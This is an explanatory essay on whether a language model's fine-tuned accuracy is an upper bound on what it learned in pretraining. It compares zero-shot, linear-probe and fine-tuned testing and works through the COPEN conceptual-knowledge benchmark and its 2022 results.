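# Fine-tuned accuracy as an upper bound on what pretrained language models know

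## Pretraining, fine-tuning and three ways to test what a model knows

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It picks up most of its abilities in a first, general stage of training on large amounts of writing. Researchers want to know how much grammar and how many facts it has learned by the end of that stage, and how well it grasps what animals or machines are like. One method is to train the model a little further on examples from a test and then measure its accuracy on questions from the same test that it has not seen. Some researchers treat this accuracy as an upper bound on what the model knew before the extra training.

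The first stage, pretraining, sets a network's parameters. These are the millions or billions of adjustable numbers it contains. The network predicts a word in a real text, and the training procedure then shifts every parameter slightly to make the right word more probable. Some models predict the next word, while others, such as Google's BERT from 2018, fill in blanked-out words. The larger version of BERT has 340 million parameters and was trained on about 3.3 billion words of Wikipedia and books. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, give the example of a sentence about Dante's birth in 1265 with the birthplace missing. A network that fills this blank with "Florence" must hold some trace of the link between the two names, which is why researchers speak of knowledge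 in the parameters. Pretrained knowledge here means what a model could answer from pretraining alone if someone asked in the best possible way.

Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained parameters on labelled examples of one task, such as statements marked true or false or questions paired with answers. There are usually thousands of examples, which is tiny compared with the pretraining text. A network can memorise the answers to items it has trained on, so researchers fine-tune it on some of a test's items and score it on the held-out rest. They often use a third, smaller set to decide when to stop training. The split keeps memorised answers from raising the score only if the training and test items differ. *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023), a survey of tests of factual knowledge, lists overlap between training and test items among the risks of adapting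 a model before testing it.

### Knowledge of kinds

The true-or-false statement "Mammals raise their young on milk" comes from COPEN, a benchmark that Peng, Wang and colleagues (2022) built to test conceptual knowledge.

Most earlier tests covered facts about single entities. Such a fact links a subject to an object through a relation, as "born in" links Dante to Florence. Conceptual knowledge is knowledge of kinds. It covers which things belong to a kind (Dolly the cloned sheep and the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat are both mammals), how kinds nest (mammals are animals) and what properties the members of a kind have. Members of a kind inherit its properties, so if mammals raise their young on milk, we can infer that horses do too. The broader kind need not share those properties, since animals in general don't raise their young on milk.

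Unlike knowledge of kinds, a fact about one entity, such as Dante's birthplace, doesn't help a model infer the same fact about another, such as Petrarch's. Knowledge of kinds is also harder to learn from text, because writers tend to take it for granted and because frequent co-occurrence of words can be mistaken for it. Peng and colleagues point out that Dolly the sheep appears in text with the United Kingdom more often than with Grumpy Cat, although Dolly and Grumpy Cat are both animals. A model that had learned only which names appear together would wrongly match Dolly with the United Kingdom.

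### One statement, three tests

The zero-shot score comes from a model that has had no training on examples of the test, and its parameters stay fixed. The researcher gives the model the milk statement in a form close to its pretraining text, for instance followed by "true" or "false", and compares the probabilities it assigns to the two versions. The more probable version counts as its answer. The researcher can add up the probabilities of all the words or look only at the word "mammals". Peng and colleagues tried several such scoring rules for each model and reported the one that did best.

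A linear probe leaves the model frozen as well but adds a small classifier beside it. The statement passes through the network, which turns it into a list of numbers, usually several hundred of them, at its last layer. Call that list *h*. The classifier computes a weighted sum

*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

and answers "true" if *s* is above zero. Training on the labelled items sets only the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The milk statement, if it is a held-out item, then goes through the same network and the same sum. Peng and colleagues give the usual reason for trusting the result: a classifier this simple has too little capacity to learn the task by itself, so its accuracy should come mainly from what the network's numbers already contain.

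Fine-tuning runs the model through the labelled training statements, often several times, and adjusts all its parameters to make the correct labels more probable. T5, a Google model that handles every task as text in and text out, receives the word "verify" followed by a statement and learns to produce "true" or "false". At test time it gets the milk statement without the label. By then it has trained on the 3,274 training statements in the true-or-false part of COPEN, which has another 4,758 held out.

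### Why a low zero-shot score proves little

A model can fail a question because it lacks the answer or because the question suits it badly, and the zero-shot score does not distinguish between these. Petroni and colleagues built LAMA, an early test of facts in language models, with one fill-in-the-blank template for each relation. They found that other templates did better or worse, and concluded that they were measuring a lower bound on what the models know. In one of their examples, "English bulldog is a subclass of", the larger BERT ranked "dogs" first, "breeds" second and the expected answer, "dog", third. A measure that looks only at the first choice counts this as a miss, although that choice is just the plural of the expected answer.

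Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried to raise the lower bound in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* They collected alternative wordings from Wikipedia, made others by translating templates into German and back, and used a separate set of known facts to choose among them. The smaller BERT answered 31.1% of the LAMA items correctly with the handwritten templates, 34.1% with the best single wording for each relation, and 39.6% with a weighted combination of wordings. Replacing "is a subclass of" with "is a type of" raised accuracy on that relation by 22.7 percentage points. The model's parameters were the same throughout. Some of the gain from the combination may come from the known facts used to set the weights, but those facts can't easily explain the gain from replacing a database phrase with an ordinary one.

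Accuracy needs to be corrected for guessing before it can serve as a lower bound on what a model knows. On a true-or-false test with equal numbers of true and false items, a model that knows nothing scores about 50%. If it knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so a score of 60% corresponds to knowing 20% of the answers. LAMA has a milder version of this problem, since always giving the most common answer for each relation scores 22.0%.

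Rewording the prompt still tests knowledge through the model's output, which may not show everything the model knows. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared output-based scores with a linear probe on three open models of seven to nine billion parameters. For each of about 1,700 questions, the study collected up to a thousand distinct answers from the model, added the correct answer if it was missing, and measured how often each score ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. The probe beat every output-based score in all three models, by a relative average of 40%, with gaps ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 tries. However, the probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions about the same four relations (spouses, manufacturers,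 record labels and authors), while the output-based scores had no such training, so part of the gap could reflect what the probe learned from its labels.

### Formats that hide what small models can do

Psychologists who study children know this difficulty. Babies of six to nine months will look towards an object that someone names, long before they can name it themselves, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. A test's task demands are the things it requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure.

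Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether such demands weigh more on weaker models. They took 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of them fine-tuned, and tested the same abilities in an easier and a harder format. For number-pattern analogies and trick arithmetic problems, the harder format made the model write out the answer, and the easier one compared the probabilities of fixed options. For word prediction and grammar, the harder format asked an explicit question. The easier one read the probabilities directly: does the model find "Rachelle had bought that chair" more probable than the same sentence ending in "chairs"? Where the result was an accuracy *p*, Hu and Frank measured the gap between formats in log odds,

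gap = log[*p*(easy) / (1 − *p*(easy))] − log[*p*(hard) / (1 − *p*(hard))],

and for word prediction they used the difference in log probability.

The gap shrank as models grew, and this effect was statistically significant in three of the four domains. The exception was trick arithmetic, where larger models also had a strong tendency towards the intuitive wrong answer. Training time had a similar effect. In tests at ten points in the training of one model, OLMo 7B, its ability at analogies and word prediction appeared earlier in the easier format than in the harder one. So a small model and a large one may differ less in what they have learned than their scores on an explicit question suggest. However, the gap barely changed with size in the Pythia family of models on three of the tasks' accuracy measures, and Hu and Frank tried only one wording for each explicit question.

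Other work from the same period suggests the same conclusion. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) studied a memory task in which the participant must say whether the current item matches the one shown two or three steps earlier. They attributed the poor scores of several open models at least partly to a failure to understand the task, whereas an earlier paper had attributed poor scores to limited memory. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) found no evidence that a model's explicit judgments about grammar draw on its own sentence probabilities.

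*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) repeated Hu and Frank's comparison in October 2026 on 17 newer models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. It used 282 pairs of sentences that differ only in which word is stressed. For example, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" can answer the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", but "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" hardly can. Sentence probabilities beat chance in every model. When asked explicitly, small models did badly and larger ones did better, as the earlier result would predict.

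In some larger models, however, the order reversed. The biggest Gemma 4 model scored 95.3% when it had to choose between the two sentences, far above its score from probabilities. Pasternak attributes this to the models rarely producing capitals or italics unprompted, which distorts the probability of any sentence containing them. When Pasternak replaced the usual emphasis with random symbols, the probability scores fell further than the forced-choice scores. All these models had been further trained to follow instructions, so their scores reflect more than pretraining, but they show that which format produces the higher score can depend on the model.

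Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also found that no method was consistently best for testing inferences such as the one from "the soup is warm" to "the soup is not hot". Models mostly scored higher when asked explicit questions. The highest scores should be treated with some caution, because the expected answer to Cho's two-option questions is always option 1, so a model that tends to answer "1" would do very well.

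To get a good lower bound from zero-shot scores, a researcher therefore has to try several formats and wordings, and can never be sure of having found the best one. Fine-tuning avoids this search by using a few thousand labelled examples to show the model what the question is and what form the answer should take, though the examples may also teach it things it did not know. Peng and colleagues interpret the fine-tuned score as an upper bound on what the model knew before fine-tuning.

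## The argument for a ceiling, premise by premise

Peng and colleagues give the argument in two sentences. A pretrained network has so much capacity that, when researchers fine-tune it on a test, it will inevitably fit the test partly by using information in the training examples. Its fine-tuned score should therefore be at least as high as its prior knowledge alone would produce, and can serve as an "upper bound" on that knowledge. They repeat the idea in an appendix, but they don't estimate in either place how far the bound may exceed what the network knew.

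### What the argument assumes

The argument has two premises. The first is that, by the end of fine-tuning, the model correctly answers every test item it could have answered from pretraining alone. The second is that anything fine-tuning adds to what the model learned in pretraining can only raise the score.

The argument for a ceiling depends on the first premise. If fine-tuning leaves some of the model's knowledge hidden, or damages it, the score can end up below what the model knew. Peng and colleagues' reason is that a model picks up information from its training examples, which explains why its score may be too high but not why it can't be too low.

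If the model does keep and show everything it knew, the second premise needs almost no further argument, because training can then change the outcome only on items the model did not know. But the premise does not limit how much accuracy can rise. The ceiling is loose because the training examples might add two correct answers or two thousand.

Training can also lower the score, for example by introducing a misleading shortcut. Some of Peng and colleagues' linear probes did worse than the same models with no training, and they suggest that the probes learned shallow correlations from the training items that did not carry over to the test. Fine-tuning adjusts far more parameters than a probe does, so it could fail in the same way.

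*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines a condition close to the second premise. It calls a training procedure population-monotonic if no step, on average, increases the model's expected loss on new examples of the same sort. (Loss measures how little probability the model gives to the correct answers.) Training in small enough steps, or stopping before the model overfits, can satisfy the condition. Taking steps that are too large, training for too long, or memorising the training data at the expense of new examples can violate it.

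Even where this condition holds, it is too weak to establish a ceiling. It compares the fine-tuned model with the same model's predictions before fine-tuning, which may fall well short of what the model knows. It therefore gives some assurance that fine-tuning won't make the model worse, but not that the fine-tuned model will answer everything it could have. The condition is also about average performance, so the model may lose some answers as long as it gains enough others.

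### Counting gains and losses

Suppose that for each of the *N* items in a test, we could see whether the model knew the answer from pretraining and whether it answers correctly after fine-tuning. Every item would then fall into one of four groups.

| | Right after fine-tuning | Wrong after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Known from pretraining | *a* | *b* |
| Not known from pretraining | *c* | *d* |

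The model's pretrained knowledge, as a share of the test, is *K* = (*a* + *b*)/*N*. Its fine-tuned score is *F* = (*a* + *c*)/*N*. Subtracting one from the other gives

*F* − *K* = (*c* − *b*)/*N*.

The score is a ceiling on knowledge whenever *c* is at least as large as *b*, meaning the model has gained at least as many answers as it has lost. The first premise makes *b* zero, which is enough for a ceiling but stricter than necessary. When *b* is zero, the size of *c* determines how loose the ceiling is. A researcher who has only the fine-tuned score knows the sum of *a* and *c*, but not *b* or *c* individually.

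Take an invented test of 1,000 items on which three models all score 70% after fine-tuning.

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and retained (*a*) | 280 | 660 | 680 |
| Known but lost (*b*) | 20 | 20 | 70 |
| Not known, now right (*c*) | 420 | 40 | 20 |
| Not known, still wrong (*d*) | 280 | 280 | 230 |
| Pretrained knowledge (*K*) | 30% | 68% | 75% |
| Fine-tuned score (*F*) | 70% | 70% | 70% |

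For Model Y, the fine-tuned score overestimates *K* by only two points. Model X's *K* was less than half as large, and most of its correct answers came from fine-tuning. The ceiling fails for Model Z, because fine-tuning lost 70 correct answers and added only 20. On its own, a score of 70% is compatible with any *K* from zero to 100%. The first premise narrows the range to between zero and 70%.

Some of the items in *c* may be lucky guesses that involve no learning about the subject. The correction for guessing that applies to zero-shot scores helps here too. On a true-or-false test with equal numbers of each answer, it reduces a fine-tuned score of 70% to 40%, which lowers the ceiling by 30 points. The lower ceiling is safe only if the fine-tuned model does no worse than chance on the items it did not know, and a misleading shortcut could push it below chance.

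A similar correction works in the other direction, for lost answers. Let *r* be the share of known items that the model still answers after fine-tuning, *a*/(*a* + *b*). Since *F* must be at least *rK*, it follows that

*K* ≤ *F*/*r*.

If at least 90% of known answers survive fine-tuning, a score of 70% puts the ceiling at about 78%, which is high enough to cover Model Z. To estimate *r*, a researcher can select items the model answers reliably before fine-tuning, exclude them from training, and retest the model on them afterwards.

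In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Final accuracy on the reliably known facts was 96% when the training set contained only other known facts, and 78% when half of it was new to the model. So the right correction depends on the training set as well as the model.

### What counts as known

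The invented example assumes a sharp line between items a model knows and items it does not. Real models have no such line, so a researcher has to choose a cutoff, and that choice can determine whether the ceiling holds.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, provide enough detail to fill in the four groups for a real model, Google's PaLM 2-S. Their test has 10,481 questions about facts such as where a place is or whom someone married. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. With each set, they recorded the model's top answer and 16 randomly sampled answers, which gave 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories: those where the top answer was right with every set of examples, those where it was right with only some sets, those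 where it was never right but at least one sampled answer was, and those where no answer was right.

The model was fine-tuned on 6,142 other questions, and training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked. It then answered 43.5% of the test questions correctly. Accuracy was 98.0% on questions where the top answer had always been right, 67.6% where it had sometimes been right, 14.1% where only a randomly sampled answer had been right, and 1.8% where all 170 answers had been wrong. Multiplying these accuracies by the number of questions in each category gives approximate counts for three definitions of "known".

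| A question counts as known if | *K* | *b* (lost) | *c* (gained) | *F* − *K*, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the top answer was right with all ten sets of examples | 23.5% | 49 | 2,149 | +20.0 |
| the top answer was right with at least one set | 49.3% | 924 | 324 | −5.7 |
| any of the 170 answers was right | 67.0% | 2,518 | 62 | −23.4 |

The fine-tuned score is the same in each row. It is a loose ceiling under the strictest definition, 20 points above what the model knew, and is not a ceiling under the other two.

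The middle row comes closest to measuring pretrained knowledge, if that means what a model could answer when asked in the best possible way. The bottom row probably overstates it. One of the paper's examples asks for the occupation of Scott McGrew, a journalist. The model's top answers included "film director" and "actor", and "journalist" appeared only among the random samples. A model that just named common occupations would sometimes be right. Chance could inflate the middle row too, since only one of ten sets of examples has to produce a correct answer. But the middle row could also be too low, because ten sets of examples in one question format don't cover all the ways of asking. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) found that models hold more facts than even the best single prompt reveals.

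Weak knowledge also affects how a model learns. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) tracked a model as it learned to match medical terms with their codes in a standard catalogue of disease signs. The model learned fastest where it already held some trace of the right pairing, finishing those terms by the tenth pass through the training data, while it was still learning the others up to the twentieth. The paper suggests that fine-tuning may strengthen an existing link for the first group and has to build one for the second. Whether a faintly known item that becomes a correct answer counts as "retained" or "learned" depends partly on the threshold for counting it as already known.

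### Why holding out the test items is not enough

One might reply that *c* must be small in any well-run experiment, because the model never trains on the test items. Fine-tuning can't teach the model answers that aren't in its training data, so any correct response must come from pretraining.

This reply is somewhat persuasive for isolated facts, such as Dante's birthplace. The 1.8% accuracy that Gekhman and colleagues report on questions unknown to the model seems to support it. But they counted a question as unknown only if the model had failed it 170 times, each time after seeing four worked examples of the same kind of question. Questions with answers that are easy to guess from such examples would already be in one of the known categories. Their result therefore supports the narrower claim that fine-tuning rarely supplies an answer the model could not even guess.

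Holding out the test items stops a model from repeating memorised answers, but the model can still learn from the training examples in at least three other ways.

The simplest way is to learn how often each answer occurs. If 60% of the statements in both the training and the test set are true, a model that learns to answer "true" every time will score 60%. On questions with many possible answers, it can learn which answers are common and guess those when it doesn't know.

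Cues in the wording can also help a model. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) found that simple statistical models with no pretraining could predict some facts after training on a separate set, for instance by learning that cars with "Chevrolet" in their name come from Chevrolet. Cues can also come from the way researchers build a test. Peng and colleagues produced candidate false statements by taking true ones and replacing the name of the kind with another, and annotators then checked the labels. A model might learn from the training items that an odd-sounding pairing of words usually means "false", and get many held-out statements right without grasping the property in question.

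The examples can also teach a general rule. Suppose a model has not learned, before fine-tuning, how properties pass from broader kinds to narrower ones, and the training statements repeatedly pair a property of a broad kind with the same property of a narrower kind. If the model learns that narrower kinds share the properties of broader ones, it can apply this rule to kinds it has never trained on. It may need only a few examples. In the best case, each true-or-false label rules out half of the remaining candidate rules, so ten labels are enough to single out one rule from 1,024. Using a simplified learner, Donoway and colleagues make the related point that a single example can identify the rule if every other candidate gives a different answer for that example.

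The same fact makes fast learning hard to interpret. When a handful of examples produces a large gain in accuracy, the model may have already known the right rule and needed the examples only to identify it as the one the test required (elicitation), or it may have learned the rule from the examples (teaching). The gain looks the same in both cases. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) warns against treating fine-tuning on demonstrations as mere elicitation, because good enough demonstrations may teach the model behaviour that it would not have produced by itself.

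The reply is therefore weakest for conceptual knowledge, which consists largely of facts that do generalise from one case to another. To reduce this risk, Peng and colleagues drew the training and test items from separate branches of their hierarchy of kinds, so that no kind appears in both. When they split the items at random instead, every model they fine-tuned scored higher on all three COPEN tasks, although the test items were still held out. Separating the kinds removes that leak, but it can't stop a model from learning a rule, a cue or a label frequency that holds across all kinds.

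### What low and high scores support

A low fine-tuned score is stronger evidence about what a model knows than a high one. If a model scores 35% after fine-tuning and the first premise holds, it knew at most 35% of the answers. This is true even if the ceiling is loose, because any help from the training examples means the model knew even less. Peng and colleagues use this reasoning to conclude that their models systematically lack conceptual knowledge, since the models stayed well below ordinary people even after fine-tuning.

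The conclusion still depends on the first premise. A model may score 35% because it knew little, or because the fine-tuning failed to bring out what it knew. Anyone relying on a low score should therefore have some evidence that known answers survive the training, such as an estimate of *r*. An estimate based on reliably known items may be too high, however. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, 98% of the answers that had been right every time survived, against 68% of those right only some of the time. With *r* at 0.68, a score of 35% would allow *K* to be as high as 51%.

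If a model scores 95% after fine-tuning, the ceiling argument implies only that it knew at most 95% of the answers beforehand. The score doesn't show how much it knew, because a model that knew little would also score 95% if its training examples gave the answers away. We need a separate reason to believe that the training taught the model very little before we can conclude from a high score after a little fine-tuning that it already knew the answers.

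The zero-shot score can't supply that reason. Corrected for guessing, it gives a lower bound on what the model knew. If both bounds hold, a model that scores 20% zero-shot and 70% after fine-tuning knew between 20% and 70% of the answers before fine-tuning. The 50-point gap could be knowledge that zero-shot testing missed, knowledge gained in fine-tuning, or any mixture of the two.

### Comparing models

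Researchers often care less about one model's score than about the difference between two. It's tempting to think that the looseness cancels out in a comparison, since both models train on the same examples. For two models that take the same test, the accounting gives

*F*₁ − *F*₂ = (*K*₁ − *K*₂) + [(*c*₁ − *b*₁) − (*c*₂ − *b*₂)]/*N*.

The looseness cancels only if the term in square brackets is zero, meaning that both models made the same net gain from fine-tuning. We have little reason to expect this of models that differ in size, because a larger model may learn more from the same examples. If a small and a large model each know 40% of the answers before fine-tuning, and make net gains of 10 and 25 points, they finish at 50% and 65%. A chart of fine-tuned scores would then make knowledge appear to grow with size, even though both models started with the same amount. The order can even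 reverse if the model that knew slightly more at the start learns less from the examples.

Peng and colleagues question whether the gains they saw on COPEN after fine-tuning come from what the models already knew. Larger models generally did better, but the improvement with size was clearer after fine-tuning than in the zero-shot and linear-probe scores. Zhong and colleagues similarly find that when a method for testing factual knowledge can exploit patterns in its training data, relative accuracy becomes hard to interpret.

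Fine-tuning the same base model on different collections of reasoning examples can also lead to substantially different performance, according to *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026). The model's pretrained knowledge was the same each time, so the differences must come from *b* and *c*.

Despite these problems, we can still conclude that one model knew less than another if its fine-tuned score (its ceiling) is lower than the other's zero-shot score (the other's floor), with both scores corrected for guessing. This assumes that fine-tuning brought out everything the first model knew. On that assumption, a model with a ceiling of 35% knew less than a model with a floor of 45%, however much either could have learned from the training examples. If the two models' ranges between floor and ceiling overlap, we can't tell from the scores which one knew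 more.

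## The COPEN benchmark and its fine-tuned ceiling

The amount by which a fine-tuned score exceeds what a model already knew depends largely on what the training examples have in common with the test items. Peng and colleagues avoided this overlap when they built COPEN in 2022, but they also measured how allowing it changed the scores. Their results give some idea of how large the excess can get.

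COPEN is based on a hierarchy of concepts compiled by hand from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and Wikidata, a database that volunteers edit. The hierarchy leaves out rare and unusual concepts and puts people, whom DBpedia files under animals, at the top level. It has 446 concepts, 23 of them at the top, and covers about 45 million Wikidata entries. The benchmark has about 24,000 items, divided among three tasks.

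### The three tasks

In the similarity task, the model gets the name of an entity and must pick the one candidate out of 21 that is the same kind of thing. For Inter Milan, the right answer is Pohang Steelers, a South Korean football club. The city of Milan is a wrong answer, although it appears in text with Inter Milan far more often. Peng and colleagues wanted to defeat models that rely on words appearing together, so they measured association with GloVe, an older system that represents words as lists of numbers based on co-occurrence. They chose the right answer with the weakest association to the given entity from five possibilities, and favoured wrong candidates with a stronger association than the right answer had.

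The properties task consists of true-or-false statements like the one about mammals and milk. The test set also includes 102 chains that each apply one property to a series of nested kinds. A model gets credit for the milk chain only if it labels the statement true for horses and mammals and false for animals.

In the third task, concept in context, the model picks the kind that best fits an entity in a given sentence. In "Dolly is running on the grassland", where Dolly is a horse, the options are horse, mammal and animal. The expected answer is "animal", because the sentence doesn't show what kind of animal Dolly is. Some entities belong to several chains of kinds. Jimmy Carter was a politician, a writer and a businessman, and in a sentence about nominating someone to a court, the best fit is "politician".

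| Task | Training items | Test items | Chance | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 4,462 | 3,909 | 4.8% | 79.5% |
| Properties, single statements | 3,274 | 4,758 | 50.0% | 91.4% |
| Properties, chains | none | 102 | 7.2% | 91.2% |
| Concept in context | 2,888 | 2,368 | 27.7% | 85.6% |

The human scores are less exact than they look. For similarity, people with no linguistic training saw a few examples and then answered 1,000 test questions. For single statements and concept in context, the score is how often one annotator agreed with the majority of three others. The single-statement score covers only the 2,159 statements that four people had labelled, all of them originally candidates for false statements, whereas the models were tested on all 4,758. A gap of a few points between a model and people on the single-statement task would therefore mean little.

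Training items come from 11 of the top-level kinds, including people, organisations, languages and awards. Test items come from the other 12, such as species, places, foods and diseases. A model might train on football clubs and politicians and then be tested on mammals and glaciers, so it can't reuse what it learned about any one kind. Peng and colleagues also have researchers submit their models' predictions to a website to get a test score.

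The development items, which determine when training stops, cover the same top-level kinds as the training items, and this may lower the models' test scores. Training stops when the model does best on those kinds, which may not be when it does best on new ones.

### Scores from 2022

Peng and colleagues tested the base versions of six models, with roughly 110 to 220 million parameters each. Each cell gives the zero-shot, linear-probe and fine-tuned accuracy in percent, in that order. The linear-probe and fine-tuned scores are averages of three runs.

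| Model | Similarity | Single statements | Chains | Concept in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 20.3 / 16.1 / 27.3 | 49.4 / 61.6 / 68.1 | 22.5 / 24.2 / 23.2 | 37.6 / 34.3 / 49.5 |
| RoBERTa | 15.5 / 12.0 / 22.3 | 49.2 / 61.9 / 72.0 | 21.6 / 13.1 / 18.3 | 31.4 / 30.0 / 52.6 |
| GPT-2 | 7.9 / 4.3 / 20.1 | 51.5 / 64.8 / 70.4 | 14.7 / 14.4 / 20.3 | 32.3 / 34.5 / 54.2 |
| GPT-Neo | 7.9 / 11.0 / 18.3 | 52.2 / 62.2 / 68.2 | 22.5 / 15.0 / 19.0 | 32.6 / 39.6 / 47.4 |
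| BART | 14.4 / 8.4 / 21.0 | 48.7 / 58.5 / 68.2 | 20.6 / 10.5 / 16.7 | 33.6 / 43.7 / 51.3 |
| T5 | 15.2 / 4.9 / 27.9 | 55.9 / 66.9 / 72.5 | 22.5 / 18.0 / 18.0 | 42.3 / 24.7 / 53.2 |

Fine-tuning improved every model's scores on all three tasks, excluding the chains, but every model stayed far below people. The zero-shot scores on single statements are nearly useless as a lower bound. When the researchers compared only the probabilities of the answer words, all 16 models and sizes scored between 46.7% and 48.5%. This range is so narrow that many of the models were probably giving the same answer to nearly every statement.

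The largest model, T5 with 11 billion parameters, improved from 24.8% accuracy zero-shot to 43.7% after training on similarity, and from 41.3% to 57.3% on concept in context. On single statements it improved from 49.9%, no better than chance, to 78.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning of a model this large took too much compute, so Peng and colleagues used BitFit, which trains only the bias terms (constants that a network adds at each layer). They cite earlier work in which such methods did about as well as full fine-tuning. Because BitFit adjusts fewer parameters, the model may learn less from the examples, which would make its score a tighter upper bound on what it already knew. But the model may also adapt less well to the question format, and then the score would miss more of that knowledge.

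After correction for guessing, this model's floor and ceiling are 21% and 41% on similarity, 0% and 57% on single statements, and 19% and 41% on concept in context. The corrected human scores are 78%, 83% and 80%.

### Letting training and test share kinds

To test the effect of keeping the kinds in training and test separate, Peng and colleagues pooled each task's items and split them again at random into sets of the same sizes. The test items were still held out, but the same kinds now appeared in both training and test. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning and linear probing. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent with separate kinds, then with shared kinds.

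| Model | Fine-tuned: similarity | Fine-tuned: statements | Fine-tuned: context | Probe: similarity | Probe: statements | Probe: context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 27.3 → 63.4 | 68.1 → 75.4 | 49.5 → 65.4 | 16.1 → 20.0 | 61.6 → 64.1 | 34.3 → 46.5 |
| RoBERTa | 22.3 → 61.0 | 72.0 → 77.0 | 52.6 → 66.6 | 12.0 → 12.3 | 61.9 → 65.9 | 30.0 → 45.4 |
| GPT-2 | 20.1 → 49.9 | 70.4 → 72.7 | 54.2 → 65.4 | 4.3 → 5.2 | 64.8 → 67.2 | 34.5 → 39.0 |
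| GPT-Neo | 18.3 → 44.3 | 68.2 → 71.2 | 47.4 → 62.5 | 11.0 → 15.4 | 62.2 → 64.6 | 39.6 → 58.3 |
| BART | 21.0 → 54.7 | 68.2 → 73.1 | 51.3 → 67.4 | 8.4 → 9.4 | 58.5 → 62.6 | 43.7 → 50.2 |
| T5 | 27.9 → 50.6 | 72.5 → 77.6 | 53.2 → 67.6 | 4.9 → 4.7 | 66.9 → 68.8 | 24.7 → 33.9 |

When the training and test data shared kinds, fine-tuned accuracy rose by an average of 31 points on similarity, 14 on concept in context and 5 on single statements. BERT's similarity score more than doubled, rising by 36 points. Its pretraining was the same in both experiments, so fine-tuning produced two different ceilings for the same pretrained model. The researchers conclude that models easily learn conceptual knowledge from the training data when kinds are shared, and that the scores would then overstate what the models knew from pretraining.

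The random split also added people and organisations to the test, and these may be easier than fungi and glaciers. Zero-shot scores on the new test sets would show whether they are, but the paper doesn't give any. The linear probes offer a partial check because they were tested on the same new items. On similarity they gained less than two points on average, so easier questions are unlikely to explain most of the 31-point rise in the fine-tuned scores. But on concept in context the probes gained 11 points, nearly as much as the fine-tuned models. Either those questions became easier, or a linear classifier can learn something simple from the shared kinds, such as which level of a familiar chain is usually right.

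Similarity may have risen so much because the items reuse the same entities. The researchers took 50 entities for each of 174 concepts, or 8,700 at most, and built 9,487 items from them with 22 entities in each, so an average entity appears about 24 times. After a random split, nearly every entity in a test question will also have appeared in training, sometimes as the right answer to a different question. A model can learn from the training questions that Pohang Steelers goes with other football clubs without seeing the test question about Inter Milan.

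Separating the kinds removes this help, but the GloVe filter may have left a cue that works for any kind. Suppose half of all randomly drawn entities are less closely associated with the question than the right answer is. Peng and colleagues kept such entities only a fifth of the time, so about one wrong candidate in six would be less closely associated than the right answer. The right answer would then typically rank about fourth from the bottom among the 21 candidates. A model could learn to avoid closely associated names from questions about football clubs and languages, then apply the same rule to fungi. They don't report a test for this cue, so some of the gain from fine-tuning could come from it even with separate kinds.

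### Shared words

Peng and colleagues also removed items in which the question and answer shared a word, such as Stanford University and University of California. They tested the six models zero-shot on 688 similarity items and 1,200 context items with such shared words. Accuracy on the similarity items ranged from 34.0% to 75.9%, compared with 7.9% to 20.3% without a shared word. BART's accuracy rose the most, from 14.4% to 75.9%. Accuracy on the context items ranged from 43.8% to 62.7%, compared with 31.4% to 42.3% without a shared word.

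These models had no training on COPEN, so the result concerns the zero-shot floor. A zero-shot score can overstate what a model knows if the wording gives the answer away. A model could match two names containing "University" without knowing anything about universities, and it would score the same as a model that did know. Using the clue isn't always a mistake, though, since a person would also guess that both names belong to universities.

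### Where the expected order breaks down

If zero-shot accuracy is a floor and fine-tuned accuracy is a ceiling, fine-tuned accuracy should never be the lower of the two. On the chains, it was lower for four of the six base models. T5 fell from 22.5% to 18.0%, BART from 20.6% to 16.7%, GPT-Neo from 22.5% to 19.0% and RoBERTa from 21.6% to 18.3%.

This may well be noise. There are only 102 chains, so each drop is a difference of three to five chains, and the standard error of a single score is about four points. The zero-shot scores are also suspect. BERT, GPT-Neo and T5 all scored exactly 22.5%, three times the chance rate, although they were near chance on single statements. A model that always answers "true" gets a chain right whenever the property holds throughout it, so it can beat random guessing on chains without knowing how kinds nest.

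The smallest version of T5 gives clearer evidence, which the paper doesn't discuss. Its zero-shot score on similarity was 11.6%. Three fine-tuning runs, which differed only in their random seed, scored 10.1%, 17.6% and 6.9%. With 3,909 test items, the sampling error is about half a point, so the third run scored well below zero-shot. All three runs started from the same pretrained parameters, so the low score came from the fine-tuning. A researcher who had run only the third seed would have reported a ceiling below the model's zero-shot score.

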